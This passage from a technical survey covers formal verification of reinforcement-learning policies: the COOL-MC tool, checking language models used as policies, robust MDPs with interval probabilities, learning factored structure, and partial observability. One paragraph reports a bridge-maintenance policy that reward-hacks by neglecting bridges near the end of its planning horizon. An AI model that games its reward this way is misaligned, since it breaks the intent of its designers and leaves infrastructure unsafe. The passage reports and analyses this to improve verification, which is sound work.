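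COOL-MC keeps the measurements in a separate list. To get the policy's action in a state, the tool looks up the state's 47 values and passes them to the network. It also uses the values to attach labels, such as "high organ-failure score", so that formulas can refer to clinical conditions. Storm never receives the measurements, so it cannot delete irrelevant features or exploit independence between them. This does no harm here because the model has only 717 states.

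### Which inputs the policy relies on

A policy can have an excellent score for the wrong reasons. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, check for this by *pruning* an input, which means setting all the weights that lead from it into the network to zero. They then rebuild the chain with the pruned policy and recompute the safety probability. The change in this probability measures how much the policy's safety depends on that input.

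In the collision environment, removing one coordinate reduced the probability of staying safe for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. In the taxi environment, the policy still finished two jobs with probability 1 without one of the passenger's coordinates. These probabilities are exact for the altered networks, but interpreting them requires care. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one alone changes little. A pruned network also behaves as if the removed input were always zero, which may be a meaningful value, such as "no fluid given".

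For the sepsis policy, removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other input. In a second test, Gross shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the states and recorded how often the chosen action changed. The previous fluid dose had the largest effect in 93.4% of the states. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This could fail for patients whose past dose and condition do not match as they do in the model.

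The result may also be explained by how the network was trained. It had to learn the best action for each of about 700 fixed lists of measurements, so any feature that distinguishes those lists would help. In that case, the result shows how this network recognises its states, but not what good treatment depends on. Under either explanation, the concern about new patients remains, and the survival probability of 0.8751 does not reflect it.

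### Three bridges and one budget

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-Bridge Network Maintenance*, studies a model with factored dynamics, in which three bridges change independently given the policy's choices. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The other four features are the remaining budget, the year within a four-year budget cycle, the year within a 20-year plan, and a flag for the random starting conditions. Each year, the policy chooses for every bridge whether to do nothing (0 units), carry out minor maintenance (1 unit) or major maintenance (2 units), or replace it (4 units), with a budget of 10 units per cycle.

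The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. The chain for the main safety property, that no bridge fails, has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. The chain has about a sixth of the MDP's states but only one in 224 of its transitions, mainly because the policy picks one of up to 63 affordable combinations of actions in each state.

| Event within 20 years | Probability under the trained policy | States in the chain |
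|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 |
| A bridge reaches condition 2 or below | 0.1191 | 13,766 |
| A bridge is in poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 |
| The budget runs out | 0.0000012 | 27,033 |

The chains differ in size because the tool stops wherever the event has already occurred. The event "poor condition" happens early in many runs, so its chain is the smallest.

Checking the full MDP shows that the lowest possible probability of each of these events is 0. Some other policy would therefore avoid failure with certainty, so the whole 3.55% risk of failure is due to the trained policy. Checking only the trained policy would not have shown this. The policy would meet a 5% limit on the risk of failure but not a 1% limit. The absolute figures should not guide real maintenance, because Gross made up many of the deterioration probabilities.

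One experiment changed what the policy observes. COOL-MC can replace a feature's value before the network receives it, while the model continues with the true value. Gross used this *remapping* to show the policy the last four-year cycle at every step. The probability of failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754, so the policy maintains the bridges less well when its input indicates that the plan is about to end.

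Gross calls this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the policy earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. The model rewards saving money in the last years but applies no penalty if a bridge fails in year 21. The verified probability also counts only failures within the 20 years. A more informative requirement would also limit the probability that the plan ends with a bridge in poor condition.

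Gross also measured how strongly a small change in each input affects the network's output. Among the three bridges, the condition of bridge 1 had the largest effect, even when bridge 2 was the one in poor condition. Gross interprets this as a bias, but the probability of failure stayed at 0.0354 when the policy received only a coarse rating for bridge 1, with three levels instead of ten. A strong effect on the output does not necessarily matter for safety, and because the bridges differ, equal sensitivity to all three may not be ideal.

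Gross and colleagues also have a more cautious method for coarse readings. If a fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the policy would choose at any of them. The result is a small MDP instead of a chain, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probability the true policy could have with such a gauge.

### Other ways to verify a trained policy

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes *step-wise* methods, which examine a single decision, from *multi-step* methods, which follow the policy and its environment over time. It also separates formal guarantees from probabilistic ones, which hold only with a certain confidence. Building an induced chain is a multi-step method. It computes a probability, but the guarantee is formal because the computation covers every run of the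 model.

Most mature tools are step-wise, meaning they check individual decisions. For a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, such a tool might prove that the network never chooses "forward", whatever small errors the sensors make. The proof covers infinitely many readings, whereas COOL-MC tests the network only on the finite list of states in its chain. A step-wise tool doesn't need a model of the environment, but it has to analyse the network's internal calculations, which is NP-hard for common types of network. It also can't detect when a policy drifts into danger over time through steps that are each acceptable.

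Some newer methods search for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%. Designers can use the unsafe regions these methods find to retrain the network where it fails.

Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle for multi-step methods, and list transformers (the networks behind language models) and policies with memory among the open problems. Many step-wise tools rely on assumptions that transformers' internal calculations do not meet. Building an induced chain avoids this problem because it requires only the network's outputs, but the long histories on which transformers often base their decisions remain a difficulty.

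### Language models as policies

In its experiments, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* replaces the trained network with a language model. For each new state, the tool inserts the feature values into a written description of the task and asks the model for the next action. A small program extracts the action from the reply, or uses a default action if the reply is invalid. The random seed is fixed, so the same state always gives the same reply. The verification result applies to the language model together with the prompt and the extraction program, and rewording the prompt creates a new policy.

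The researchers tested five small open models on three standard tasks. The table gives the probability of the unsafe event.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent on ice falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
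| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading. The agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and any route passes through at least seven cells. Mistral's chain has only four states, so the agent never reaches its goal. The numbers of states and transitions match a policy that always tries to move up from the top row, so that the agent only slides sideways. Checking a requirement to reach the goal without falling into the water would have revealed this failure.

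These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. The method's slowness is a more lasting problem, because it needs one reply per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, took more than four hours on the ice task, although its chain has only 17 states. Even at one second per reply, a chain as large as the one in the bridge study would take nearly eight hours.

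A language model can also suggest repairs to a separate trained policy. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained a network to control a cleaning robot and used Storm to find the states in which its action led directly to a failure. They described each state to GPT-4 Turbo, asked what had gone wrong, and replaced the network's action with the one GPT-4 Turbo suggested. The probability of running out of energy fell from 0.603 to 0.406. Using the network's second-choice action instead raised the probability to 0.660. Only about three quarters of the explanations the researchers reviewed were sensible, but this did not undermine the safety figure, because they rebuilt the Markov chain after the changes and checked it again.

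*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead uses PCTL to check the text that a language model generates. There is no separate environment. Each step adds a *token*, a word or part of a word, and the method considers only the most probable tokens at each step because the number of possible texts would otherwise be unmanageable. The formulas can express properties such as the quality or bias of the text.

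Agents based on language models are harder to check than any of these examples because they act on a long record of earlier messages and results, and a memoryless policy would need that whole record as its state. None of the 38 studies included in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to the plans of such agents. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, a system outside those 38 studies, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent is running and checks the learned model.

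## Learning the feature tables from data with error bounds

Every calculation so far treats the numbers in the feature tables as exact. In practice they often come from counting how often events occurred, and counts vary by chance. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that any method based on sampling can get the probabilities wrong.

Suppose an engineer estimates a running machine's failure probability by watching it for 100 steps, with its neighbour up, and counting the failures. The true probability is 0.1, but nine or fewer failures occur in about 45% of such trials. Nine failures give an estimate of 0.09. Even if the engineer knows all the other numbers exactly, the highest two-step risk in the two-machine plant is then calculated as 0.0467 instead of 0.0541. The limit is 0.05, so nearly half the time the engineer would wrongly conclude that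 every policy is safe, even though the model checker made no error.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

The remedy is to replace each estimated distribution with an uncertainty set of all distributions consistent with the data. The simplest kind gives an interval for each probability. A standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which covers the true probability with at least the chosen confidence. For nine failures in 100 observations, the 95% interval runs from 0.042 to 0.164.

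The two-step risk for an operator who always idles is 0.017 at one end of this interval and 0.109 at the other, so we can't tell from the data whether it is below 0.05. Even 1,000 failures in 10,000 observations would put the risk between 0.0498 and 0.0587, a range that still includes 0.05.

A *robust MDP* is an MDP with uncertainty sets in place of single distributions. Suilen and colleagues call the imaginary opponent who picks from these sets "nature". A policy's *robust value* is its value against the worst choices nature can make. For a risk that the agent wants to keep low, the Bellman update becomes

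$$p_j(s) = \min_a \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, p_{j-1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the uncertainty set for action $a$ in state $s$. This finds the policy with the lowest guaranteed risk. To check that every policy is safe, the verifier replaces the minimum with a maximum, and to check a single policy, the verifier uses that policy's action. The update is valid if the sets are *rectangular*, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for others.

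The bound holds for the real system only if all the intervals are right at once. Let $\beta$ be the error probability that the verifier accepts overall. If there are $U$ unknown probabilities, each interval gets an error probability of $\beta/U$, and the chance that at least one of them misses is then at most $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, therefore, the true model lies in the learned set, and

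$$\Pr\big[\text{true risk of } \pi \;\le\; \text{robust risk of } \pi\big] \;\ge\; 1-\beta$$

for the policy $\pi$ that the verifier computed from the data.

The probability in this statement is over the possible datasets. If many engineers each collected fresh data and computed a bound, we would expect at most a fraction $\beta$ of the bounds to be wrong, and no engineer could tell from the bound alone whether theirs was. The number of observations must be fixed in advance. An engineer who recomputes the bound after every batch and stops as soon as it meets the limit has more chances to get a wrong bound than $\beta$ accounts for.

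### Why factoring saves data

In the flat model of the 20-machine line, a learner must estimate a separate distribution for each of about 22 million state-action pairs and visit each pair repeatedly. The factored model has only four distributions: "just serviced", "running", "running beside a broken neighbour" and "broken". When all the machines are up and the operator idles, each step produces 20 observations of a running machine, so 500 such steps yield 10,000. These observations apply to every state in which some machine runs beside a working neighbour, including states the plant has never visited.

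Factoring also means that the error probability $\beta$ is split over fewer unknowns. With $\beta = 0.01$, each of the four distributions gets 0.0025. In the flat model, idling alone has about 3.5 billion transitions, which leaves about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ for each. This matters less than one might expect. By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval from $n$ observations with error probability $\delta$ needs a half-width of at most

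$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

so the smaller $\delta$ requires only about four times as many observations for the same width. Most of the saving comes from pooling the observations.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have known about this saving since the late 1990s. Diuk, Littman and Strehl report in *Efficient exploration and learning of structure in factored-state MDPs* that several algorithms behave nearly optimally in all but a number of steps polynomial in the size of the feature tables, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. But these algorithms are designed to achieve a high expected reward, while verification requires a bound on a particular policy's worst-case behavior.

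### Combining the intervals of several features

Schnitzer and colleagues compute such bounds by giving each feature its own uncertainty set. Nature picks one distribution from each set, and the product formula combines them. Suppose machine 1 fails with probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and machine 2 fails independently with probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The possible joint distributions assign probability $pq$ to "both fail", $p(1-q)$ to "only machine 1 fails", and so on, for $p$ and $q$ in these ranges.

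This set is not convex. Mixing the distributions for $p=0.2, q=0.1$ and $p=0.6, q=0.3$ in equal parts gives a distribution in which machine 1 fails with probability 0.4, machine 2 fails with probability 0.2, and both fail together with probability 0.10. If the machines were independent, both would fail together with probability 0.08, so the mixture is outside the set. Optimising over a non-convex set is difficult in general, and earlier methods for robust factored MDPs used computationally demanding non-linear solvers or approximations without guarantees.

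Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case still lies at a product of corner points, where each feature's distribution is at a corner of its own set. If the distributions of all features but one are fixed, the expected risk is linear in the remaining distribution, so that distribution can be moved to some corner without lowering the risk. Repeating this for each feature in turn moves every distribution to a corner.

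In the example there are four corners. Suppose the risks after this step are again 0.01 with both machines up, 0.1 with only machine 1 up, 0.3 with only machine 2 up, and 1 after total failure. The expected risks are then:

| | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.2$ | 0.0892 | 0.1316 |
| $p = 0.6$ | 0.2296 | 0.3208 |

The worst case is 0.3208. The difficulty is the number of corners, which is $2^{20}$ for a single state and action when each of twenty machines has an interval. A single feature with 20 values can have 184,756 corners, and possibly more.

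**Interval arithmetic** avoids the corners by multiplying the ends of the intervals, which is the shortcut that fails in compositional proofs. PRISM's modelling language uses it to combine modules with interval probabilities. Here it gives the following ranges:

| Outcome | Range | A permitted choice | True product with the same first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
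| Only machine 1 fails | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Only machine 2 fails | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Neither fails | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The third column adds up to 1 and stays within every range, but no values of $p$ and $q$ produce it. The probability that both machines fail can be 0.18 only if $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, and those values determine the other three entries, shown in the last column. Interval arithmetic allows such impossible distributions, so it gives a worst-case risk of 0.3368 instead of 0.3208.

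**McCormick envelopes** come from global optimisation and exclude many of these distributions. They replace the product $pq$ with a new variable $h$ and bound it by linear inequalities. Since $p \ge 0.2$ and $q \ge 0.1$, the product $(p-0.2)(q-0.1)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives the first inequality below. The other ends of the intervals give the remaining three:

$$\begin{aligned} h &\ge 0.1p + 0.2q - 0.02, & h &\ge 0.3p + 0.6q - 0.18,\\ h &\le 0.1p + 0.6q - 0.06, & h &\le 0.3p + 0.2q - 0.06. \end{aligned}$$

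At $p=0.4$ and $q=0.2$, for example, $h$ must lie between 0.06 and 0.10, around the true value of 0.08, whereas interval arithmetic allows anything from 0.02 to 0.18. The solver treats the other three outcomes the same way and requires the four new variables to sum to 1. The result is a linear program, and in this example its maximum is the exact value, 0.3208.

Both shortcuts only add distributions to the true set, so they can overstate the worst-case risk but never understate it. Factoring the uncertainty reduces the data a verifier needs, but neither shortcut removes the state explosion, because the computation still covers the flat state space. The linear program has a variable for every joint outcome, so for 20 running machines it would need about 80 million inequalities for one state and action.

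### How much the methods gain

Schnitzer and colleagues added all three methods to PRISM. In one test model, which has 11,153 states, two aircraft fly towards each other on a grid, and each can climb, descend or fly straight. One must reach the far side without a collision while the other manoeuvres arbitrarily. The table shows the guaranteed probability of a safe arrival when every transition probability of each aircraft may be off by a given amount.

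| Possible error | Exact (all corners) | McCormick | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ±0.025 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| ±0.04 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| ±0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With an error of ±0.025, the exact method took 2,536 seconds, McCormick envelopes took 44, and interval arithmetic took 6. The McCormick result agreed with the exact one to every reported digit on all seven test models and at all six error levels. The theory guarantees only that the McCormick result errs on the safe side, so this accuracy is an empirical finding. Small errors add up quickly over a flight. In the table, an uncertainty of four percentage points per probability lowers the guarantee to 0.56.

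In a second experiment, the program learned the probabilities by simulating the system. The researchers ran a flat learner on a million trajectories, recorded the guarantee it reached, and counted how many trajectories the factored methods needed to match it. All guarantees held with 99.99% confidence.

| Model | Guarantee to match | Flat | Distance bounds | Interval arithmetic | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
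| Aircraft | 0.50 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Two delivery drones | 0.07 | 1,000,000 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |
| Computer network | 35.34 (reward) | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |

The "distance bounds" column refers to an older factored approach. It bounds the total difference between each feature's estimated and true distributions, then adds up these bounds to get one for the joint distribution.

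The savings are large, but they were measured against low targets, such as a guarantee that drones arrive safely with probability at least 0.07. That guarantee has no practical use, and a useful one would take more data. The tighter bounds add little or no time overall, because the learner needs fewer trajectories. McCormick envelopes reached the target sooner than interval arithmetic on three of the five models tested, including the drones (2,555 seconds against 24,416), and later on the other two, including the aircraft (290 seconds against 130).

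### Tables linked by a common cause

Pooling works when two transitions have exactly the same probability, but sometimes a modeller knows only that the probabilities are related in another way. In the plant, a machine beside a broken neighbour fails three times as often as usual, so the two probabilities could be $\theta$ and $3\theta$ for some unknown wear rate $\theta$. If the data put the first between 0.07 and 0.14 and the second between 0.24 and 0.45, dividing the second interval by 3 puts $\theta$ between 0.08 and 0.15. Both bounds on $\theta$ must hold, so it lies between 0.08 and 0.14, which narrows the intervals for both probabilities.

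Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) develop this idea in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. One of their models is of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. After 100,000 simulated trajectories, pooling identical probabilities bounded the probability that a good policy meets the rover's requirement between 0 and 0.797. Also using the weighted-sum formulas narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515, with 99.9% confidence, and took 115 seconds instead of 92.

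Shared parameters make the uncertainty sets non-rectangular, because the same $\theta$ applies in every state, and finding the best robust policy is then NP-hard in general. The rover result comes from a relaxation that first uses all the data to find the possible range of each formula, then lets the values within these ranges vary independently across states and actions. As with McCormick envelopes, the relaxation only enlarges the set of allowed values, so the bounds remain valid.

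The data may also contradict the formulas. If the second interval in the plant had been 0.45 to 0.6, $\theta$ would have had to be at least 0.15 and at most 0.14. If the formulas are right, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most $\beta$, so it is evidence that they are wrong. The verifier can then use the separate intervals instead.

### When nobody knows the parents

All these guarantees assume that the modeller knows the state space and which features depend on which. If the model omits an important parent, more data narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities. Several algorithms therefore try to learn the parents too, although they still assume that the recorded features make up the whole state. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) presents a provably efficient algorithm that learns the parents while acting.

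A later version of their idea appears in Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*. The learner needs an upper limit $m$ on the number of parents, and starts with every set of $m$ features as a candidate. If a candidate contains all the true parents, adding other features should not change the predictions by more than chance would explain. For machine 7 in the line, the true parents are machines 6 and 7. Suppose the learner considers the candidate containing machines 7 and 12, and machine 6 is down a tenth of the time. The estimated failure probability is about 0.12. When the learner adds machine 6, the estimate splits into 0.1 when machine 6 is up and 0.3 when it is down. After enough observations, the learner rejects the candidate.

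With high probability, the test never rejects the true set. It may also fail to reject a wrong set, but only while that set's predictions differ from the true set's by no more than the margin that the data allow. That margin can be wide for rare situations, so a dependence that matters only in rare emergencies could go unnoticed for a very long time. With the constants in the published test, rejecting the wrong candidate for machine 7 would take more than 10,000 observations with machine 6 down.

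Rosenberg and Mansour prove a worst-case upper bound on *regret*, the total reward the learner loses compared with the best policy. The bound is about $\binom{n}{m}\sqrt{L}$ times as large when the learner doesn't know each feature's parents, where $n$ is the number of features, $m$ is the number of parents per feature, and $L$ is the number of rows in the largest table. For 20 binary features with two parents each, this factor is about 380. In an experiment with four servers, the learner rejected the wrong parent sets and did about as well as one that knew the structure.

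Limiting regret does not limit risk. To encourage exploration, the algorithm plans with the surviving sets that give the highest predicted reward. A verifier would instead need to assume the worst case among the surviving sets. Because the true set is very probably one of them, the resulting bound on risk would be valid, but it might be loose until the algorithm had rejected most of the wrong candidates.

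### Improving on an existing policy

*Safe policy improvement* gives a guarantee relative to a policy already in use. The program receives records of that policy and must return one that, with high probability, is at least nearly as good. Where it has too few observations, it keeps to the old policy. Simão and Spaan (2019) adapted this approach to known factored structure in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*. Their theoretical bound grows with the number of entries in the feature tables instead of the number of states. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen pursue the same goal in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) by using known formulas that relate probabilities to each other.

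In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), Simão and Spaan drop the assumption that the parents are known. They use learners that output either a prediction, which is accurate with high probability, or "I do not know". In the second case, the program follows the old policy. One of these learners compares candidate sets of parents two at a time. Whenever the two sets give different predictions, it adds each one's squared error to that set's total, and after enough such cases it discards the set with the larger total.

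On a simulated stock market, the program found the optimal policy from about 50 trajectories when it knew the parents, 200 when it had to learn them, and 10,000 when it used a flat model. In a taxi problem with only four features, learning the parents had no advantage over the flat model. Simão and Spaan chose the thresholds for "enough observations" to use little data while the program still behaved safely in the tests, so these figures don't show how much data a proven guarantee would need. The guarantee is also relative to the old policy, so if the old policy is dangerous, the new one may be just as dangerous.

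### A faster search with weaker guarantees

Comparing all possible sets of parents quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features give 190 sets of two but 15,504 sets of five. *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics* (Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues, 2015) presents G-SCOPE, an algorithm that instead adds one parent at a time, always the feature that changes the prediction most. It stops when no remaining feature makes a clear difference or when the data run out. G-SCOPE is meant for evaluating a new policy using only records of an old one.

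On random models with 20 binary features, G-SCOPE was slightly less accurate than a method that knew the true parents, and much more accurate than methods that built no model. In the taxi problem with very few trajectories, G-SCOPE did better than the method that knew the parents, because its smaller tables needed less data.

The search can fail when parents matter only in combination. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two sensors has tripped, and each sensor independently trips half the time. Knowing one sensor's state does not help predict the alarm, so G-SCOPE would add neither. Hallak and colleagues prove an error bound only under assumptions that exclude such cases and require true parents to stand out from other features.

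Even then, the bound is proportional to the square of the number of steps, so 200 steps multiply the errors in the learned tables by 40,000. The bound also depends on how often the old policy produced the combinations of parent values that the new policy will encounter. If the old operator never let machine 1 stay down, the records don't show how machine 2 behaves beside a broken neighbour, and the bound for a new operator who allows this is infinite.

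## What a factored model can and cannot express about an environment

The learning methods above assume that the recorded features make up the whole state, which is impossible in some environments. A finite MDP cannot represent an exact real-valued position, a queue that may grow without limit, or a second agent with its own aims. It can represent complications such as common causes of failure and gradual wear, but they make the factored description longer. Extra features or longer tables can remedy most of these limits.

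### Common causes

Suppose both machines in the plant are up and the operator idles. Each fails with probability 0.1, so if they fail independently, both fail in the same step with probability 0.01. Now suppose that some of the failures come from power cuts, which occur with probability 0.05 per step and stop both machines. If each machine still fails 10% of the time overall, it fails in a step without a cut with probability (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ 0.053. The probability that both fail is then

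$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053,$$

more than five times the figure from independent tables. An engineer who estimates each machine's table separately will not notice, because each machine's failure rate is the same with or without the common cause. For 20 machines the gap is enormous. Independent tables give a probability of $10^{-20}$ that all of them fail at the first step, and the power cut alone makes it at least 0.05.

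The omission can change whether verification finds a safe policy. In the original plant, the best operator keeps the two-step risk at 0.0104, well within the limit of 0.05. If a power cut also stops a machine that the operator is servicing, no operator can get the risk below $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so no policy meets the limit.

One remedy is to add a *power* feature and draw its new value first in each step. The machines' tables then refer to that value through within-step arcs, as in the sand castle example. The new feature needs one row and doubles every machine's table, so the idle tables for 20 machines grow from 78 rows to 157. In PRISM, where updates can read only old values, the machines would react to a power cut one step late. To correct this, the modeller has to add an initial step that draws only the power value, and raise the step limit by one.

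A within-step arc from machine 1 to machine 2 also works and needs no new feature. Machine 2 fails with probability 0.526 if machine 1 fails in the same step, and 0.053 if it stays up. This becomes awkward with 20 machines, because if any machine stays up, there was no power cut, so each machine's table has to refer to the new values of all the machines before it.

Wider error margins do not solve the problem. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, prove that an uncertainty set formed as a product of separate sets for each feature cannot contain a distribution in which the features are dependent, however wide the separate sets are. In the plant with power cuts, the probability that both machines fail is 0.053, and the probability that only machine 1 fails is 0.047. A product distribution can match these two numbers only if machine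 1 fails with probability 0.1 and machine 2 with probability 0.526. The probability that only machine 2 fails would then be 0.474, but the true figure is 0.047.

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) handles some dependent features with a weighted mixture of product models. Modelling the power cut this way takes two product models: one with weight 0.05, in which both machines certainly fail, and one with weight 0.95, in which they fail independently. This doubles the space the tables take up. Ten separate causes of this kind could require $2^{10}$ product models, whereas ten extra features would describe them more compactly.

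Boutilier and colleagues note a similar growth for events outside the agent's control. If such events are correlated, the modeller has to give a probability for each subset of them. Dividing time into steps causes a further difficulty when the order of events within a step matters. If new mail arrives in the same step in which the office robot collects the mail, the result depends on which happened first. The modeller must also write a rule for each combination that has an effect of its own. For example, lifting one side of a table spills a glass of water standing on it, but lifting both sides together does not.

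### Features the agent cannot see

A policy for an MDP may use every feature of the current state, but a real controller can use only what its sensors measure. A *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a rule, possibly random, that determines what the agent observes at each step. Its policies may depend only on the observations and actions so far.

A proof that every policy is safe still holds when some features are hidden from the controller. A policy that ignores those features is still a policy of the MDP, so the maximum risk over all MDP policies remains an upper bound. A proof that some policy is safe may not apply to the controller, because the policy with the minimum risk may rely on information the controller will not have. Suppose the plant's operator cannot see which machines are down. The operator's best plan is to service machine 1 and then machine 2,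 which gives a two-step risk of 0.0120. An operator who can see which machines are down achieves 0.0104. With a risk limit of 0.011, the MDP has a safe policy, but the operator who cannot see which machines are down has none.

Volk and colleagues show the same effect with their board game. Hiding the trees from the players makes no difference in the original game, since they can count the fruit they have picked. In a variant where someone removes fruit at random before the game starts, the best winning probability is 0.6657 for players who see the trees and 0.6599 for players who don't.

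To act well, the agent has to maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states. After servicing machine 1 once, the operator who cannot see believes that both machines are up with probability 0.855, only machine 1 with probability 0.095, only machine 2 with probability 0.045, and neither with probability 0.005. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there may be infinitely many beliefs. Even in a factored model, an exact belief about 20 machines may need a number for each of the million states, because features become correlated over time, as the idle machines did after two steps.

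Verification becomes much harder when the state is only partially observable, even if the model lists every state. An algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in an MDP in polynomial time. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the known results for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs). Deciding whether some policy earns a given total reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that, without a step limit, no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target for every POMDP, even to within 1/3.

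Safety is easier, because an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding the unsafe states for ever. The algorithm may still take very long, since even deciding whether some policy avoids them with certainty is EXP-hard, according to *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026). PRISM and Storm compute valid lower and upper bounds for POMDPs by examining a finite selection of beliefs, but in general the bounds are not guaranteed to meet.

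Checking an existing controller avoids most of this difficulty. The verifier keeps the hidden features in the model, passes only the visible ones to the controller, and builds the induced chain as before.

### Memory

Extra features can store any limited stretch of history that affects the next step, such as the age of a machine.

Suppose a machine's failure probability depends on the number of steps since its last service, counted from 0 to 9. The model then needs a ten-valued age feature for each machine, as a parent in that machine's table. For 20 machines, the idle tables grow from 78 rows to 980, which is still easy to handle, but the number of flat states grows from about a million to $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$.

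The modeller could reduce the number of states by replacing the counter with a two-valued feature that changes from "new" to "worn" with probability 0.1 per step. The change takes ten steps on average, but its timing is random. It happens within the first five steps with probability 0.41, whereas a machine that wears out after exactly ten steps is never worn by then. If the safety requirement has a deadline, this difference may change the verification result.

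Delays also require memory in the state. If the operator's commands take three steps to reach the machines, the state must include the three commands still on their way, which adds three features with 21 values each and multiplies the number of flat states by up to 9,261. The same construction works for slow sensors. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that when the agent learns each state after a constant delay, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with a larger state, which makes it much easier than a general POMDP. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *probabilistic timed automata*, which add clocks to an MDP, for systems with real-time deadlines and time-outs.

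### Continuous quantities

To represent a position or a speed in a finite model, the modeller divides its range into intervals. With $\kappa$ intervals for each of $n$ features, the grid has $\kappa^n$ cells. The first two rows below come from Nazeri and colleagues and the last two from Mathiesen and colleagues. All four models specify each probability as an interval instead of a single number.

| Model | Features | Intervals per feature | Cells | Flat memory | Factored memory |
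|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered vehicle | 3 | 50 | 125,000 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Robot on a plane | 4 | 30 | 810,000 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Linear system | 6 | 8 | 262,144 | 1.1 TB | 0.24 GB |
| Linear system | 7 | 8 | 2,097,152 | 70 TB | 2.3 GB |

The flat figures for the linear systems include zero entries, which makes the reduction in size look larger. In general, a flat model needs $2\kappa^{2n}$ numbers per action and a factored one needs $2n\kappa^{n+1}$. The factored count still grows exponentially in $n$ because both research groups store a separate set of table rows for every starting cell. Seven features with 30 intervals each would produce about 22 billion cells.

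The tables often list more parents than the dynamics require. For example, the robot's next horizontal position depends only on its current horizontal position, its horizontal speed and the action. If each table listed only the true parents, the robot's model would need 1,860 rows per action instead of 3.24 million. Nazeri and colleagues leave this improvement to future work. It would shorten the tables, but value iteration would still have to visit every cell.

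Some discretisations give wrong answers. Suppose a cart is somewhere in the last metre before a ledge, and each step moves it by a random distance, uniformly distributed between one metre backwards and one metre forwards. At a distance of $x$ metres from the ledge, it falls off on the next step with probability $(1-x)/2$. A model that treats this metre as one cell and places the cart in the middle puts the risk at 0.25, half the true risk for a cart right at the ledge. A sound model gives the cell the interval from 0 to 0.5, which covers the risk at every position. Splitting the cell in two narrows the interval to 0.25–0.5 for the half near the ledge and 0–0.25 for the other half.

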